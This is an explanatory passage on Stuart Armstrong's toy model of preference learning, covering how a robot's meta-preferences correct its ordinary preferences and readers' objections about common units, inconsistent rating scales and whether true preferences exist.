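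The robot's meta-preferences (preferences about its own preferences) then correct the result. One is that only preferences about the sorting bins should matter. It has enough weight to cancel the preferences about the belt, so the odd numbers disappear. Another reduces the weight of any preference about which the robot gives inconsistent answers. This is a more promising way to handle importance than using raw strength, because the robot's own judgement of its preferences affects how much they count. But the calculation subtracts the weight of a meta-preference from that of an ordinary preference, which makes sense only if the two weights are already in the same unit.

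A person's answers may not supply that unit. A commenter on the toy model pointed out that people have trouble using a consistent scale when values differ by several orders of magnitude, and don't notice it. If someone rates a minor annoyance at 2 out of 10 and a disaster at 10, we shouldn't conclude that five annoyances are as bad as the disaster. The commenter wanted a model of people that learns about such errors from evidence other than surveys.

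Another reader of Armstrong's work doubted that there are true preferences to correct the answers towards. This reader argued that people are not idealized agents, so their preferences exist only within some model of those people, and once we have chosen a model and a learning procedure, there is nothing else to check the result against. Armstrong replied that people lack consistent preferences, and that an AI system should look for a good approximation that covers their contradictions and uncertainty. He also accepts that his starting point, which identifies preferences with parts of people's mental models, is a normative assumption that the facts don't require.
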